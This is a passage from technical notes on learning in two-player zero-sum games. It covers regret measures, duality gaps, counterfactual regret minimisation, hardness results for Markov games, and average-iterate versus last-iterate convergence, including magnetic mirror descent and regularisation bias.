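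External regret is never smaller than Nash regret, because the fixed policies it compares against include an equilibrium policy, which earns at least $V^*$ per round against any opponent (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*).

Nash regret is useless for judging self-play, because the second player's Nash regret is the negative of the first player's. Two copies of a program that always plays rock both have zero Nash regret.

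### The gap of the average policies

Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the policies used over the $T$ rounds. In a matrix game the payoff is linear in each player's policy, so playing against $\bar y$ earns the average of what the same policy would have earned against $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Therefore

$$V^{*,\bar y} = \frac1T \max_x \sum_{t} V^{x,y_t}, \qquad V^{\bar x,*} = \frac1T \min_y \sum_{t} V^{x_t,y}.$$

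Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap. Adding and subtracting the payoffs the players actually received then splits it in two:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y) = \frac1T\Big[\underbrace{\max_x \sum_t V^{x,y_t} - \sum_t V^{x_t,y_t}}_{R_1} + \underbrace{\sum_t V^{x_t,y_t} - \min_y \sum_t V^{x_t,y}}_{R_2}\Big] = \frac{R_1+R_2}{T}.$$

Because this is an equality, the players' external regrets determine the duality gap of their average policies exactly. If each player uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose external regret grows more slowly than $T$ against every opponent, the gap shrinks to zero, even if the two algorithms differ.

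The identity also gives a short proof of the minimax theorem. $V^{*,\bar y}$ is at least the min-max value and $V^{\bar x,*}$ is at most the max-min value, so the min-max value exceeds the max-min value by at most $(R_1+R_2)/T$. If both players use no-regret algorithms, this bound goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the two values must be equal.

Hedge is a standard no-regret algorithm. It keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta \times \text{total}}$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. With $n$ actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and the best choice of $\eta$, its external regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln n}$. If both players in a three-action game use it, then

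$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y) \le \frac{2\sqrt{2T\ln 3}}{T} = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 3}{T}}.$$

Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes $T = 8\ln 3/0.01^2$, or about 88,000 rounds, with $\eta$ at about 0.005. A bound of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. The number of actions matters much less. With a thousand actions instead of three, a bound of 0.01 takes about 553,000 rounds. These are worst-case figures. In rock-paper-scissors, two Hedge players who start from the uniform mixture and observe expected payoffs keep playing that mixture, so their gap is zero from the first round.

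In games with several moves, the identity holds only if each average policy is the kind of mixture described earlier, in which the player draws one stored policy and follows it for the whole game. An opponent can work out from earlier moves which policy the player drew, so in a Markov game the external regrets must be measured against policies that can depend on the history of the episode.

### Dynamic regret and a cycle in matching pennies

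The total duality gap splits between the players too:

$$\sum_t \left[V^{*,y_t} - V^{x_t,*}\right] = \sum_t \left[V^{*,y_t} - V^{x_t,y_t}\right] + \sum_t \left[V^{x_t,y_t} - V^{x_t,*}\right].$$

Each sum on the right is one player's dynamic regret, which Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, define as the total shortfall from the best action in each round. External regret is measured against the best single policy for all rounds, so it can't exceed dynamic regret. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, conclude that the total duality gap is at least the sum of the external regrets. A small total gap therefore guarantees good average policies.

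If the second player has only one action, the first player's best response is the same in every round. External regret, Nash regret and the total duality gap then all equal the ordinary regret of a one-player learning problem. Xie and colleagues note the same for Markov games in which only one player has influence. The total duality gap is therefore a natural extension of one-player regret, but it is much more demanding than external regret when the opponent's actions affect the outcome.

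Four rounds of matching pennies show how much more demanding this is. The players choose HH, HT, TT and TH, with the first player's choice written first.

| Round | Choices | First player's payoff | Best response to the second player | Best response to the first player | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HH | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | HT | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | TT | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | TH | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

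The payoffs in the table are the first player's, and they add up to 0. The first player would also have earned 0 by always showing heads or always showing tails. The same is true for the second player, so both external regrets are zero. Each player showed heads twice and tails twice, so the average policies are the game's equilibrium and their duality gap is zero. But the policies played in each round had a gap of 2, the largest possible in this game, so the gaps over the four rounds add up to 8.

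The cycle arises if the loser of each round switches sides for the next one. It can go on forever, and the total gap then grows by 2 a round while the sum of the two external regrets never exceeds 2. Small external regret therefore gives no information about the players' policies at any particular moment, which matters when someone wants to keep only the latest policy.

Gradient descent moves a policy a small step in the direction that would have earned more. Cai and Zheng list it as a no-regret algorithm whose dynamic regret can grow in proportion to $T$ when all players use it. The extragradient method computes its update from the gradient one step ahead. Its dynamic regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ when all players use it, but its external regret can grow in proportion to $T$ against other opponents. Cai and Zheng's own algorithm keeps external regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ against any opponents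 and dynamic regret to order $\log T$ when all players use it.

No algorithm can guarantee small dynamic regret against every opponent, because the coin-tosser in matching pennies causes an average dynamic regret of 1 per round. Bounding the total duality gap therefore requires some control over both players. Abe and colleagues study a single learner that picks both policies. After each round, it samples a payoff matrix from its current beliefs about the game, then plays an equilibrium of that matrix. For any game with a unique equilibrium, the expected total gap grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

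### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Hedge needs a running total for every row of the matrix. In poker, each row is a complete plan, and there are far too many to track. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, instead keeps a total for each action at each information set.

For an information set $I$, let $\rho_t(I)$ be the probability that chance and the opponent would let the game reach $I$ in round $t$ if the player did everything possible to get there. Let $q_t(I,a)$ be the player's expected payoff from $I$ after choosing action $a$ there and following the current policy from then on, and let $q_t(I)$ be the expected payoff without that change. The regret at $I$ is

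$$R(I) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t(I)\,\big[q_t(I,a) - q_t(I)\big].$$

The regret is called counterfactual because $\rho_t(I)$ leaves out the player's own probability of reaching $I$. A player who currently avoids $I$ therefore still learns what to do there, and may find that $I$ is worth reaching.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's external regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets:

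$$R_1 \le \sum_{I} \max\{R(I),\,0\}.$$

A rival policy may change many decisions at once, but its total gain can be split into gains at individual information sets. Negative regrets count as zero because the rival policy doesn't have to deviate at those sets. By the average-policy identity, the duality gap of the average policies is at most the sum of the positive regrets over both players' information sets, divided by $T$. The same quantity bounds their exploitability.

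To keep each $R(I)$ small, the algorithm uses a rule now called regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its positive running total and chooses uniformly at random if no total is positive. If payoffs span a range of $\Delta$ and the player has at most $A$ actions at each information set, then each $R(I)$ is at most $\Delta\sqrt{AT}$. The player's overall regret is at most the number of information sets times this bound.

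In the one-card bluffing game from earlier, suppose both players begin by choosing every action half the time. Player 2 then calls half of all bets, so when player 1 has the Low card, a bluff loses 1/2 on average and a check loses 1. The current mixture loses 3/4, which is 1/4 worse than bluffing and 1/4 better than checking. Player 1 gets the Low card in half the deals, which halves both differences, so the running totals are 1/8 for bluffing and −1/8 for checking. Under the rule, player 1 therefore bluffs every time in the second round.

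Meanwhile, player 2 has found that calling earns more than folding and now calls every bet. A bluff loses 2, so checking would have been better by 1, or 1/2 after weighting. The totals become 1/8 for bluffing and 3/8 for checking, so player 1's bluffing rate, which had risen from 1/2 to 1, falls to 1/4 in the third round. The average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium rate of 1/3, although the theorem doesn't require the rate in any single round to settle there.

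Zinkevich and colleagues state the link between regret and equilibrium in terms of each player's separate regret. If each player's regret per round is below $\varepsilon$, the average policies form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

They tested the method on limit Texas hold'em after merging similar card sequences to make the game smaller. On each iteration, their program sampled one combination of card groups for the two players and updated only the information sets that this deal could reach. In the largest version, each iteration visited 18,496 of about 1.65 trillion positions. The table gives each policy's exploitability inside its own reduced game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand (equivalent to mbb/g in limit hold'em).

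| Card groups per betting round | Exploitability in the reduced game | Positions | Rounds of learning | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 hours |
| 6 | 3.1 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 hours |
| 8 | 2.7 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 hours |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.65 trillion | 2 billion | 326 hours on four processors |

After 200 million rounds, the program had visited each position of the largest game fewer than 2.5 times on average, and its policy's exploitability was already below 13. These figures measure how well the algorithm solved the reduced game. In real hold'em, an opponent could win more by using distinctions between cards that the reduced game leaves out.

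### Controlling only one player

In self-play, the designer chooses both policies. Against an outside opponent, the total duality gap is a poor measure of the learner, because it includes the opponent's mistakes. Xie and colleagues use Nash regret for this setting.

Nash regret is closely related to exploitability. In each episode,

$$V^* - V^{\pi^k,\nu^k} \;\le\; V^* - V^{\pi^k,*} = \mathrm{expl}_1(\pi^k),$$

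with equality when the opponent plays a best response. If the opponent does so in every episode, Nash regret equals the exploitability of the learner's policies added up over the episodes. A bound on Nash regret that holds for every opponent covers this one as well, and Xie and colleagues prove such a bound, which grows as the square root of the number of steps.

Nash regret can be far below accumulated exploitability when the opponent is weak. A player who always chooses paper against an opponent who always chooses rock has a Nash regret of −1,000 after 1,000 rounds, but an accumulated exploitability of 1,000. Low Nash regret against one opponent is therefore no evidence that a policy is safe.

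Low Nash regret also doesn't show that a player exploits the opponent's mistakes. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first $K/2$ games and paper for the rest. The uniform mixture has zero Nash regret and wins nothing on average. The best fixed policy, always playing paper, wins $K/2$. A player with low external regret would have to win nearly that much.

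*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediate benchmark, the empirical Nash value. This is the value of the game when the opponent is limited at each state to the policies they actually used there. In the example, the opponent could choose only rock or paper. The best strategy is then to play paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which earns 1/3 per game on average against either.

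| Benchmark | Payoff over $K$ games |
|---|---|
| Value of the game (Nash regret) | 0 |
| Empirical Nash value | $K/3$ |
| Best fixed policy (external regret) | $K/2$ |
| Best response in every game (dynamic regret) | $K$ |

If the opponent never changes policy, the empirical Nash value equals the payoff of the best fixed policy, so regret against that value is ordinary external regret.

### Competing with the best fixed policy in a Markov game

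Xie and colleagues left external regret against an arbitrary opponent as an open problem for Markov games. It turned out to be much harder there than in matrix games.

A Markov game with $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps can be written as a matrix game with one row for each deterministic policy, or $A^{SH}$ rows. Two actions, ten states and ten steps give $2^{100}$ rows, about $10^{30}$. Hedge's regret bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, about 69, so the number of rows isn't a problem for the bound. But running Hedge requires information the learner may not have, namely what every row would have earned in each episode. It also requires updating every row, which takes an impossible amount of computation.

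Tian and colleagues show how much more data a learner can need when it sees states and rewards but not the opponent's actions. Their example works like a combination lock with $H$ binary digits. The learner gets the high reward only by entering every digit correctly, and the opponent scrambles the states at random so that they don't reveal the learner's progress. The learner can do no better than try the $2^H$ possible combinations, so its external regret is at least of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^H K}, K\}$ over $K$ episodes. With $H = 30$, the learner would need about a billion episodes before its average regret began to fall.

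Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't remove the difficulty. Liu, Wang and Jin construct an opponent who remembers everything in the episode and uses that memory to choose the next state. The learner then faces a problem with a hidden state, even though the Markov game is fully observed, and some such problems take exponentially many episodes to learn. A similar lower bound holds if the opponent has no memory within an episode but picks at random from $H$ different policies. These lower bounds rule out low external regret in general, although Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, describe it as well established when the learner sees the opponent's actions. The guarantee they cite from Xie and colleagues is for Nash regret.

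If the opponent reveals their whole policy after each episode, the data problem largely disappears, because the learner can estimate what each of its own policies would have earned. Liu, Wang and Jin achieve external regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ in this setting with a method much like Hedge. This works when the benchmark policies depend only on the current step and state, but if they may depend on the history, the regret can again be exponential in $H$. Suppose both players choose a bit at each of $H$ steps, and the learner earns 1 only by matching the opponent's last bit. If the opponent draws a new random string for every episode, the learner matches half the time. With few enough episodes, a policy chosen in hindsight can recognise each string from its first $H-1$ bits and match the last bit every time.

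Low external regret remains computationally hard to achieve even when the opponent's policies are revealed. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, show that any polynomial-time algorithm with low external regret in Markov games could also learn parity with noise. In that problem, the learner must find a hidden subset of positions in a string of bits. It sees random strings, each labelled with whether those positions contain an odd number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe this problem is hard enough to build cryptography on. The game in the proof has only two states, and each player has two actions. Liu, Wang and Jin consider a learner who knows the whole game, sees the opponent's policy after every episode and knows the short list of policies it comes from. They prove that even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve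 low external regret unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

| Benchmark | What the learner sees of the opponent | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy, using step and state | Nothing, or actions only | Exponential in $H$ | Hard |
| The same | Whole policy after each episode | Regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ | Hard |
| Best fixed policy, using the full history | Whole policy after each episode | Exponential in $H$ if the opponent has very many policies | Hard |
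| Value of the game | Actions | Regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ | Polynomial |
| Value of the game | Nothing | Regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ | Exponential for the known $\sqrt{K}$ method; polynomial for regret of order $K^{2/3}$ |

The result in the last row is recent. Tian and colleagues achieved Nash regret of order $K^{2/3}$ without seeing the opponent's actions, using an efficient algorithm that estimates the value of each state from past visits. These estimates lag when the opponent changes policy. Suppose the learner loses nothing in a state for 990,000 episodes and then loses 1 there in each of the next 10,000. The average loss over all these episodes is still only 0.01, so the learner keeps choosing actions at earlier steps that lead to that state. Giving old episodes less weight reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

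The algorithm in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret* avoids this by keeping a large set of candidate tables of state values and shifting weight towards those that fit the observed outcomes. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{K}$ against any opponent, even when measured relative to the empirical Nash value. But with 20 states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes, the number of tables could reach about $10^{80}$.

Counterfactual regret minimisation guarantees low external regret against every opponent without contradicting any of these hardness results, because its regret bound and running time grow with the number of information sets. A Markov game written as a tree has a separate information set for each history, and a game with two states and two actions per player can produce about a billion histories in ten steps.

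The hardness results rule out one obvious way to find equilibria in Markov games, which is to run two no-regret algorithms against each other. Bai and colleagues point out that this would produce mixtures close to an equilibrium, just as in a matrix game. But if each algorithm must also cope with arbitrary opponents, it can't run in polynomial time, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. Self-play avoids the problem because the designer chooses both players' algorithms, so neither player meets the hostile opponents used in the proofs. Bai and colleagues give polynomial-time self-play algorithms that learn an approximate equilibrium. In the worst case, then, learning a best response to one unknown opponent is harder than learning an equilibrium of the whole game.

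## The gap of the latest policy and the gap of the average policy

Self-play with no-regret algorithms brings the average policies close to an equilibrium, and many guarantees for learning in games apply to that average. But people who train a neural network by self-play usually deploy the final network, whose duality gap can be large even when the average policies have a gap near zero.

Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, distinguish four kinds of convergence.

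| Kind of convergence | What must shrink to zero |
|---|---|
| Average-iterate | The gap of the average policies |
| Random-iterate | The mean of the gaps in all rounds so far |
| Best-iterate | The smallest gap in any round so far |
| Last-iterate | The gap of the current policy pair |

Last-iterate convergence implies the other three. Best-iterate convergence is hard to use because finding the best round requires estimating the gap of every stored pair of policies.

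### Gradient self-play in matching pennies

The matching-pennies cycle from earlier also appears when players change their policies gradually. Let $u$ be the first player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, and let $v$ be the same difference for the second player. The first player's expected payoff is $uv$, the duality gap is $|u|+|v|$, and the equilibrium is $u=v=0$. In gradient self-play, both players take a small step in the direction that would have earned them more:

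$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - \eta u_t.$$

Squaring and adding these gives

$$u_{t+1}^2 + v_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(u_t^2+v_t^2),$$

so the pair circles the equilibrium and moves slightly further away at every step. The average behaves quite differently. The first update says that $v_t = (u_{t+1}-u_t)/\eta$, and in the sum over all rounds everything cancels except the two ends:

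$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T v_t = \frac{u_{T+1}-u_1}{\eta T}.$$

Since $u$ stays between −1 and 1, the averages of $u$ and $v$ are both at most $2/(\eta T)$ in absolute value. These bounds hold until the spiral would take a probability outside the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose that $\eta = 0.1$ and that the first player starts by showing heads 75% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The initial gap is 0.5. After 126 steps, or about two turns around the equilibrium, the first player shows heads 97% of the time and the gap is 0.94. The average of the policies over those steps has a gap of 0.035.

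Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, note that gradient self-play cycles or diverges at any positive step size. Optimistic Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that counts the latest payoffs twice, converges in the last iterate, and its average policy reaches a gap of order $1/T$ after $T$ iterations. But Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, cite a proof that its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the game.

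### Averaging over games with several moves

In a game with several moves, the average policy has to be the mixture described earlier, in which the player draws one past policy at the start of each game and follows it to the end. Averaging the action probabilities separately at each information set can leave the player exploitable even when the mixture is not.

Suppose the first player either stops for a payoff of 0 or enters a round of matching pennies, and the second player sees this choice. The value of the game is 0. Training has produced two policies, A and B.

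| First player's policy | Probability of entering | Probability of heads after entering | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Draw A or B once per game | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average each probability separately | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If the player draws A or B with equal probability, B accounts for three-quarters of the entries. The probability of heads after entering is therefore $\tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac12$, which the second player can't exploit. The separate average gives A and B equal weight after entering, although A rarely enters. An opponent who always shows tails then wins an average of 1/3 per round played, or 1/6 per game. A program makes this mistake if it draws a new policy at every move instead of once per game.

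The reach-weighted average given earlier for policy tables avoids the mistake. In a Markov game, though, several histories can lead to the same state, so a table with one entry per state generally can't represent the mixture. The player has to remember which policy it drew.

### Averages of neural networks

Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their action probabilities. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, give this difficulty as one reason for the interest in last-iterate convergence. The two usual solutions, described by Yu and colleagues, are to store past networks or train another network to imitate them.

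Storing every policy from a run with 100,000 updates of a 50-megabyte network would take five terabytes. Storing one in every hundred would take 50 gigabytes, but the guarantee applies to the average of all the policies.

An imitation network is smaller, but any error in it can add to the duality gap. The training data also need the right weights. If all the past policies play the same number of games against the same opponent, their recorded actions appear in the correct proportions, because a policy that rarely reaches an information set contributes few examples there. If the opponent changed during training, the records at each information set give too much weight to policies whose opponents led play there.

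### Magnetic mirror descent

Regularisation avoids averaging by changing the objective so that the latest policy converges. Sokota and colleagues' method, magnetic mirror descent, adds a pull towards a fixed reference policy $m$, which they call the magnet. At a single decision, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,m) \;-\; \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t) \Big\},$$

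where $q_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,m)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{m(a)}$, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The reward term favours actions that currently earn more. The term with $\tau$ penalises policies far from the magnet, and the term with $1/\eta$ keeps each step small. The solution is

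$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \left[\pi_t(a)\, m(a)^{\tau\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\tau\eta)}.$$

With $\tau = 0$ this is Hedge, which has no last-iterate guarantee.

A version that uses squared distance in place of the KL divergence shows what the pull does to the spiral in matching pennies. If the magnet is the uniform policy, both updates from before are divided by $1+\tau\eta$:

$$u_{t+1} = \frac{u_t+\eta v_t}{1+\tau\eta}, \qquad v_{t+1} = \frac{v_t-\eta u_t}{1+\tau\eta}.$$

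Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1+\eta^2)/(1+\tau\eta)^2$. With $\eta = \tau = 0.1$, this factor is $1/1.01$, compared with 1.01 without the pull. From the same starting point, the gap falls from 0.5 to below 0.005 after 1,000 steps.

Sokota and colleagues prove that this happens in general if $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest absolute payoff in a matrix game. The distance to the solution then shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\tau\eta$ per step. The proof also covers games with hidden information when the update acts on sequence weights. Deep reinforcement learning needs a version that updates each information set separately. That version converged in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

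### The price of regularisation

The policies converge to an equilibrium of the altered game, which usually differs from the original equilibrium. With a uniform magnet, the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, $\mathcal H(x) = -\sum_a x(a)\ln x(a)$, a measure of randomness that ranges from 0 to $\ln A$ for a player with $A$ actions. The payoff in the altered game is

$$V_\tau^{x,y} = V^{x,y} + \tau \mathcal H(x) - \tau \mathcal H(y).$$

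The entropy bonus can only help a best-responding first player, and the second player's entropy is at most $\ln B$. Therefore

$$\max_{x'} V_\tau^{x',y} \;\ge\; V^{*,y} - \tau \mathcal H(y) \;\ge\; V^{*,y} - \tau\ln B.$$

By the same argument for the second player,

$$\min_{y'} V_\tau^{x,y'} \;\le\; V^{x,*} + \tau \mathcal H(x) \;\le\; V^{x,*} + \tau\ln A.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

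$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y) \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}_\tau(x,y) + \tau(\ln A + \ln B),$$

where $\mathrm{gap}_\tau$ is the duality gap in the altered game.

The bias can be substantial. Suppose the second player has only one action and the first has a thousand, one of which gives a payoff of 1 while the rest give 0.5. With $\tau = 0.1$, the first player chooses the best action only 13% of the time at the regularised equilibrium. The regularised gap is 0, but the true gap is 0.44, compared with a bound of 0.69.

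A smaller $\tau$ reduces the bias but slows convergence. Suppose each player has three actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the bias can add at most 0.005 to the gap. Then $\tau$ must be about 0.0023, and at the largest step size the theorem allows, halving the guaranteed bound on the distance to the solution takes about 134,000 steps. Cai and colleagues cite other regularised methods that reach a true gap of $\varepsilon$ in on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ steps.

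A reader therefore needs to know which gap a paper reports. With ten actions per player and $\tau = 0.05$, a regularised gap of 0.001 guarantees only that the true gap is below about 0.23. Sokota et al. report the regularised gap when they test convergence to the regularised equilibrium in Leduc poker and liar's dice, and true exploitability when they compare their method with counterfactual regret minimisation. Rudolph et al. and Yu et al. compare learned policies by true exploitability, so their figures include any bias from regularisation.

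### Removing the bias

One remedy is to reduce $\tau$ during training. Another is to keep $\tau$ fixed and move the magnet towards the current policy. Moving the magnet can work because, if each player's magnet is an equilibrium policy, those policies also solve the regularised game. Neither player can earn more by deviating from them, and deviating also incurs a penalty.

Sokota and colleagues tested both remedies in four small games, and both did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) or better. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in under 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularised method needed about 200,000.

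Holeček and Lisý write that they know of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with either change. Yu and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised form of the moving magnet, in which each round solves the regularised game exactly and uses the solution as the next magnet. Each round brings the policies strictly closer to equilibrium, and they reach one in the limit. The theorem assumes that some equilibrium lies in the interior of the policy space. With KL divergence, that means an equilibrium in which every plan has positive probability, which many games don't have. The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Yu and colleagues' practical algorithm, NashPG, replaces the exact solutions with policy-gradient training and has no convergence guarantee, but it only needs to store the current and reference policies.

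### How fast the latest policy can converge

The best possible rate depends on what the players observe. With full feedback, each player learns what every action would have earned against the opponent's current policy. In this setting, Cai and colleagues achieve a last-iterate gap of order $\ln d/T$, where $d$ is the larger of the two players' action counts.

Their method turns the average into the latest policy by having a learning algorithm propose a policy in each round while the player uses the average of all proposals so far. The algorithm needs to know how its actions would do against the opponent's latest proposal, which it can calculate because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy. If paper would earn 0.2 against the average of the opponent's first three proposals and 0.3 against the average of the first four, it would earn $4(0.3) - 3(0.2) = 0.6$ against the fourth. The method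 takes little memory for a table of probabilities, but with neural networks it would face the same averaging problem as before.

Cai and colleagues also insist that the bound hold in every round. Otherwise a designer could run any no-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds, play its average policy in round $T$ and claim last-iterate convergence.

With bandit feedback, players see only the payoff of the action they took. The average policies can still reach a gap of order $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. Fiegel and colleagues prove in *The Harder Path* that if players also can't see each other's actions, the expected gap of the latest policies can't shrink faster than $t^{-1/3}$ in general. For bounds that hold with high probability, the limit is $t^{-1/4}$.

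The proof uses two games that differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The first player must find out which game it is in to get the gap well below $\varepsilon$. In both games the second player's equilibrium policy is a fair coin, and against a fair coin all the first player's actions earn the same, so the first player cannot tell the games apart from its payoffs. If the second player's probabilities are off by $\delta$, the payoffs in the two games differ by order $\delta\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds to detect. If the second player is free to play badly, $\delta$ can be large and $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. But if its own gap must also be below about $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ can be at most about $\varepsilon$. Detection then takes $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, which gives the rate $t^{-1/4}$.

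The expected gap can shrink faster because it can be small even if the gap is occasionally large. In one of Fiegel and colleagues' algorithms, both players explore with probability of order $t^{-1/3}$ in round $t$ and otherwise use their best estimate so far. After $t$ rounds they have explored about $t^{2/3}$ times, so the estimate has a gap of order $(t^{2/3})^{-1/2} = t^{-1/3}$. Exploration adds a term of the same order to the expected gap. The players need a shared random number to explore in the same rounds.

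*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without this coordination, the latest policy's gap shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, in every round with high probability. The algorithm uses a log-barrier penalty, $-\sum_a \ln \pi(a)$, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. This keeps every action in use while the penalty's strength slowly falls. The result also covers games with hidden information. However, the theoretical constants are large, and each update in these games changes the policy over the whole game tree.

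Seeing the opponent's actions removes this obstacle, because a player can then estimate each entry of the payoff matrix separately, even if the opponent chooses actions by flipping a fair coin. Hait and colleagues use this to get a high-probability bound of order $d^2/\sqrt t$. The problem is still hard because measuring the gap of one action pair can require playing much worse pairs. In one of their examples, checking a pair with a gap of $2\varepsilon$ requires sampling pairs with a gap of $1+\varepsilon$. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the bound to order $\sqrt{d/t}$, which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors. With ten actions per player, this cuts the number of rounds needed to reach a given gap by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here too, each player uses a weighted average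 of policies proposed by an internal learner.

The table gives the best rates for matrix games, omitting logarithmic factors. All of them are for the true gap, even when the algorithm uses regularisation.

| What each player sees | Last-iterate gap | Form of the guarantee | Extra rounds needed to halve the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What every action would have earned | $1/t$ | Every round | 2 times as many | Cai and colleagues |
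| Own payoff only, with shared randomness | $t^{-1/3}$ | Expected gap in every round | 8 times | Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Own payoff only | $t^{-1/4}$ | Every round at once, with high probability | 16 times | Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 |
| Own payoff and opponent's action | $\sqrt{d/t}$ | Every round at once, with high probability | 4 times | Zhang |

In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also prove a $T^{-1/4}$ rate, for games with continuous sets of choices. Their players see the expected payoff of their mixed policies rather than the payoff of one sampled action, so the results aren't directly comparable.

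The slower rates matter most when players have to perform well while they learn. A designer who needs only one good policy at the end can let both players play badly while they explore during training, then output the average policy, whose gap is of order $t^{-1/2}$.

A small total duality gap doesn't guarantee a good last policy. Hait and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms, such as the one by Xie and colleagues, have a total gap of order $\sqrt t$ over $t$ rounds, so the policy from a randomly chosen round has an expected gap of order $t^{-1/2}$. But these algorithms occasionally try a bad action because they are still uncertain about it, which prevents last-iterate convergence even in one-player problems.

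### Last-iterate results for Markov games

In a Markov game, the players must also learn the values of future states, and these estimates change the matrix game they face in each state. Zhang handles this in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* by keeping the value estimates fixed until play has visited every state at least once. The players see the states and their own actions and payoffs, but not each other's actions. With high probability, the true gap from the worst starting state is of order $t^{-1/4}$ in all rounds simultaneously. The best earlier rate with the same feedback and form of guarantee was slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$. Two other methods had reached $t^{-1/8}$, but only for the final policies of a training run.

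Zhang's theorem assumes that, whatever fixed policies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number $L$. This rules out games in which the players can avoid a state forever, which includes most board games. The bound also depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$. Without constants and logarithms, it is

$$(A+B)\left[\frac{L+1}{(t+1)\,(1-\gamma)^{9}}\right]^{1/4}.$$

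If each player has two actions, $L = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible gap is 100. Reducing this expression to 1 would take about $10^{22}$ rounds. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the gap shrinks, but not for deciding how long a real training run should be.

Convergence is much faster when the rules are known. In each iteration, the method in Li (2026), *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, evaluates the current policy pair exactly, then solves one regularised matrix game per state to get the next pair. Without regularisation, it can cycle. With a suitably decreasing $\tau$, it takes on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2$ iterations to bring the true gap from the worst state below $\varepsilon$. Li also extends the bound on the gap that regularisation adds to cover Markov games. With entropy as the regulariser, the bound becomes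 $\tau(\ln A+\ln B)/(1-\gamma)$, because regularisation can add bias at every step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 times the bound for a single matrix game.

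## From total duality gap to a PAC guarantee

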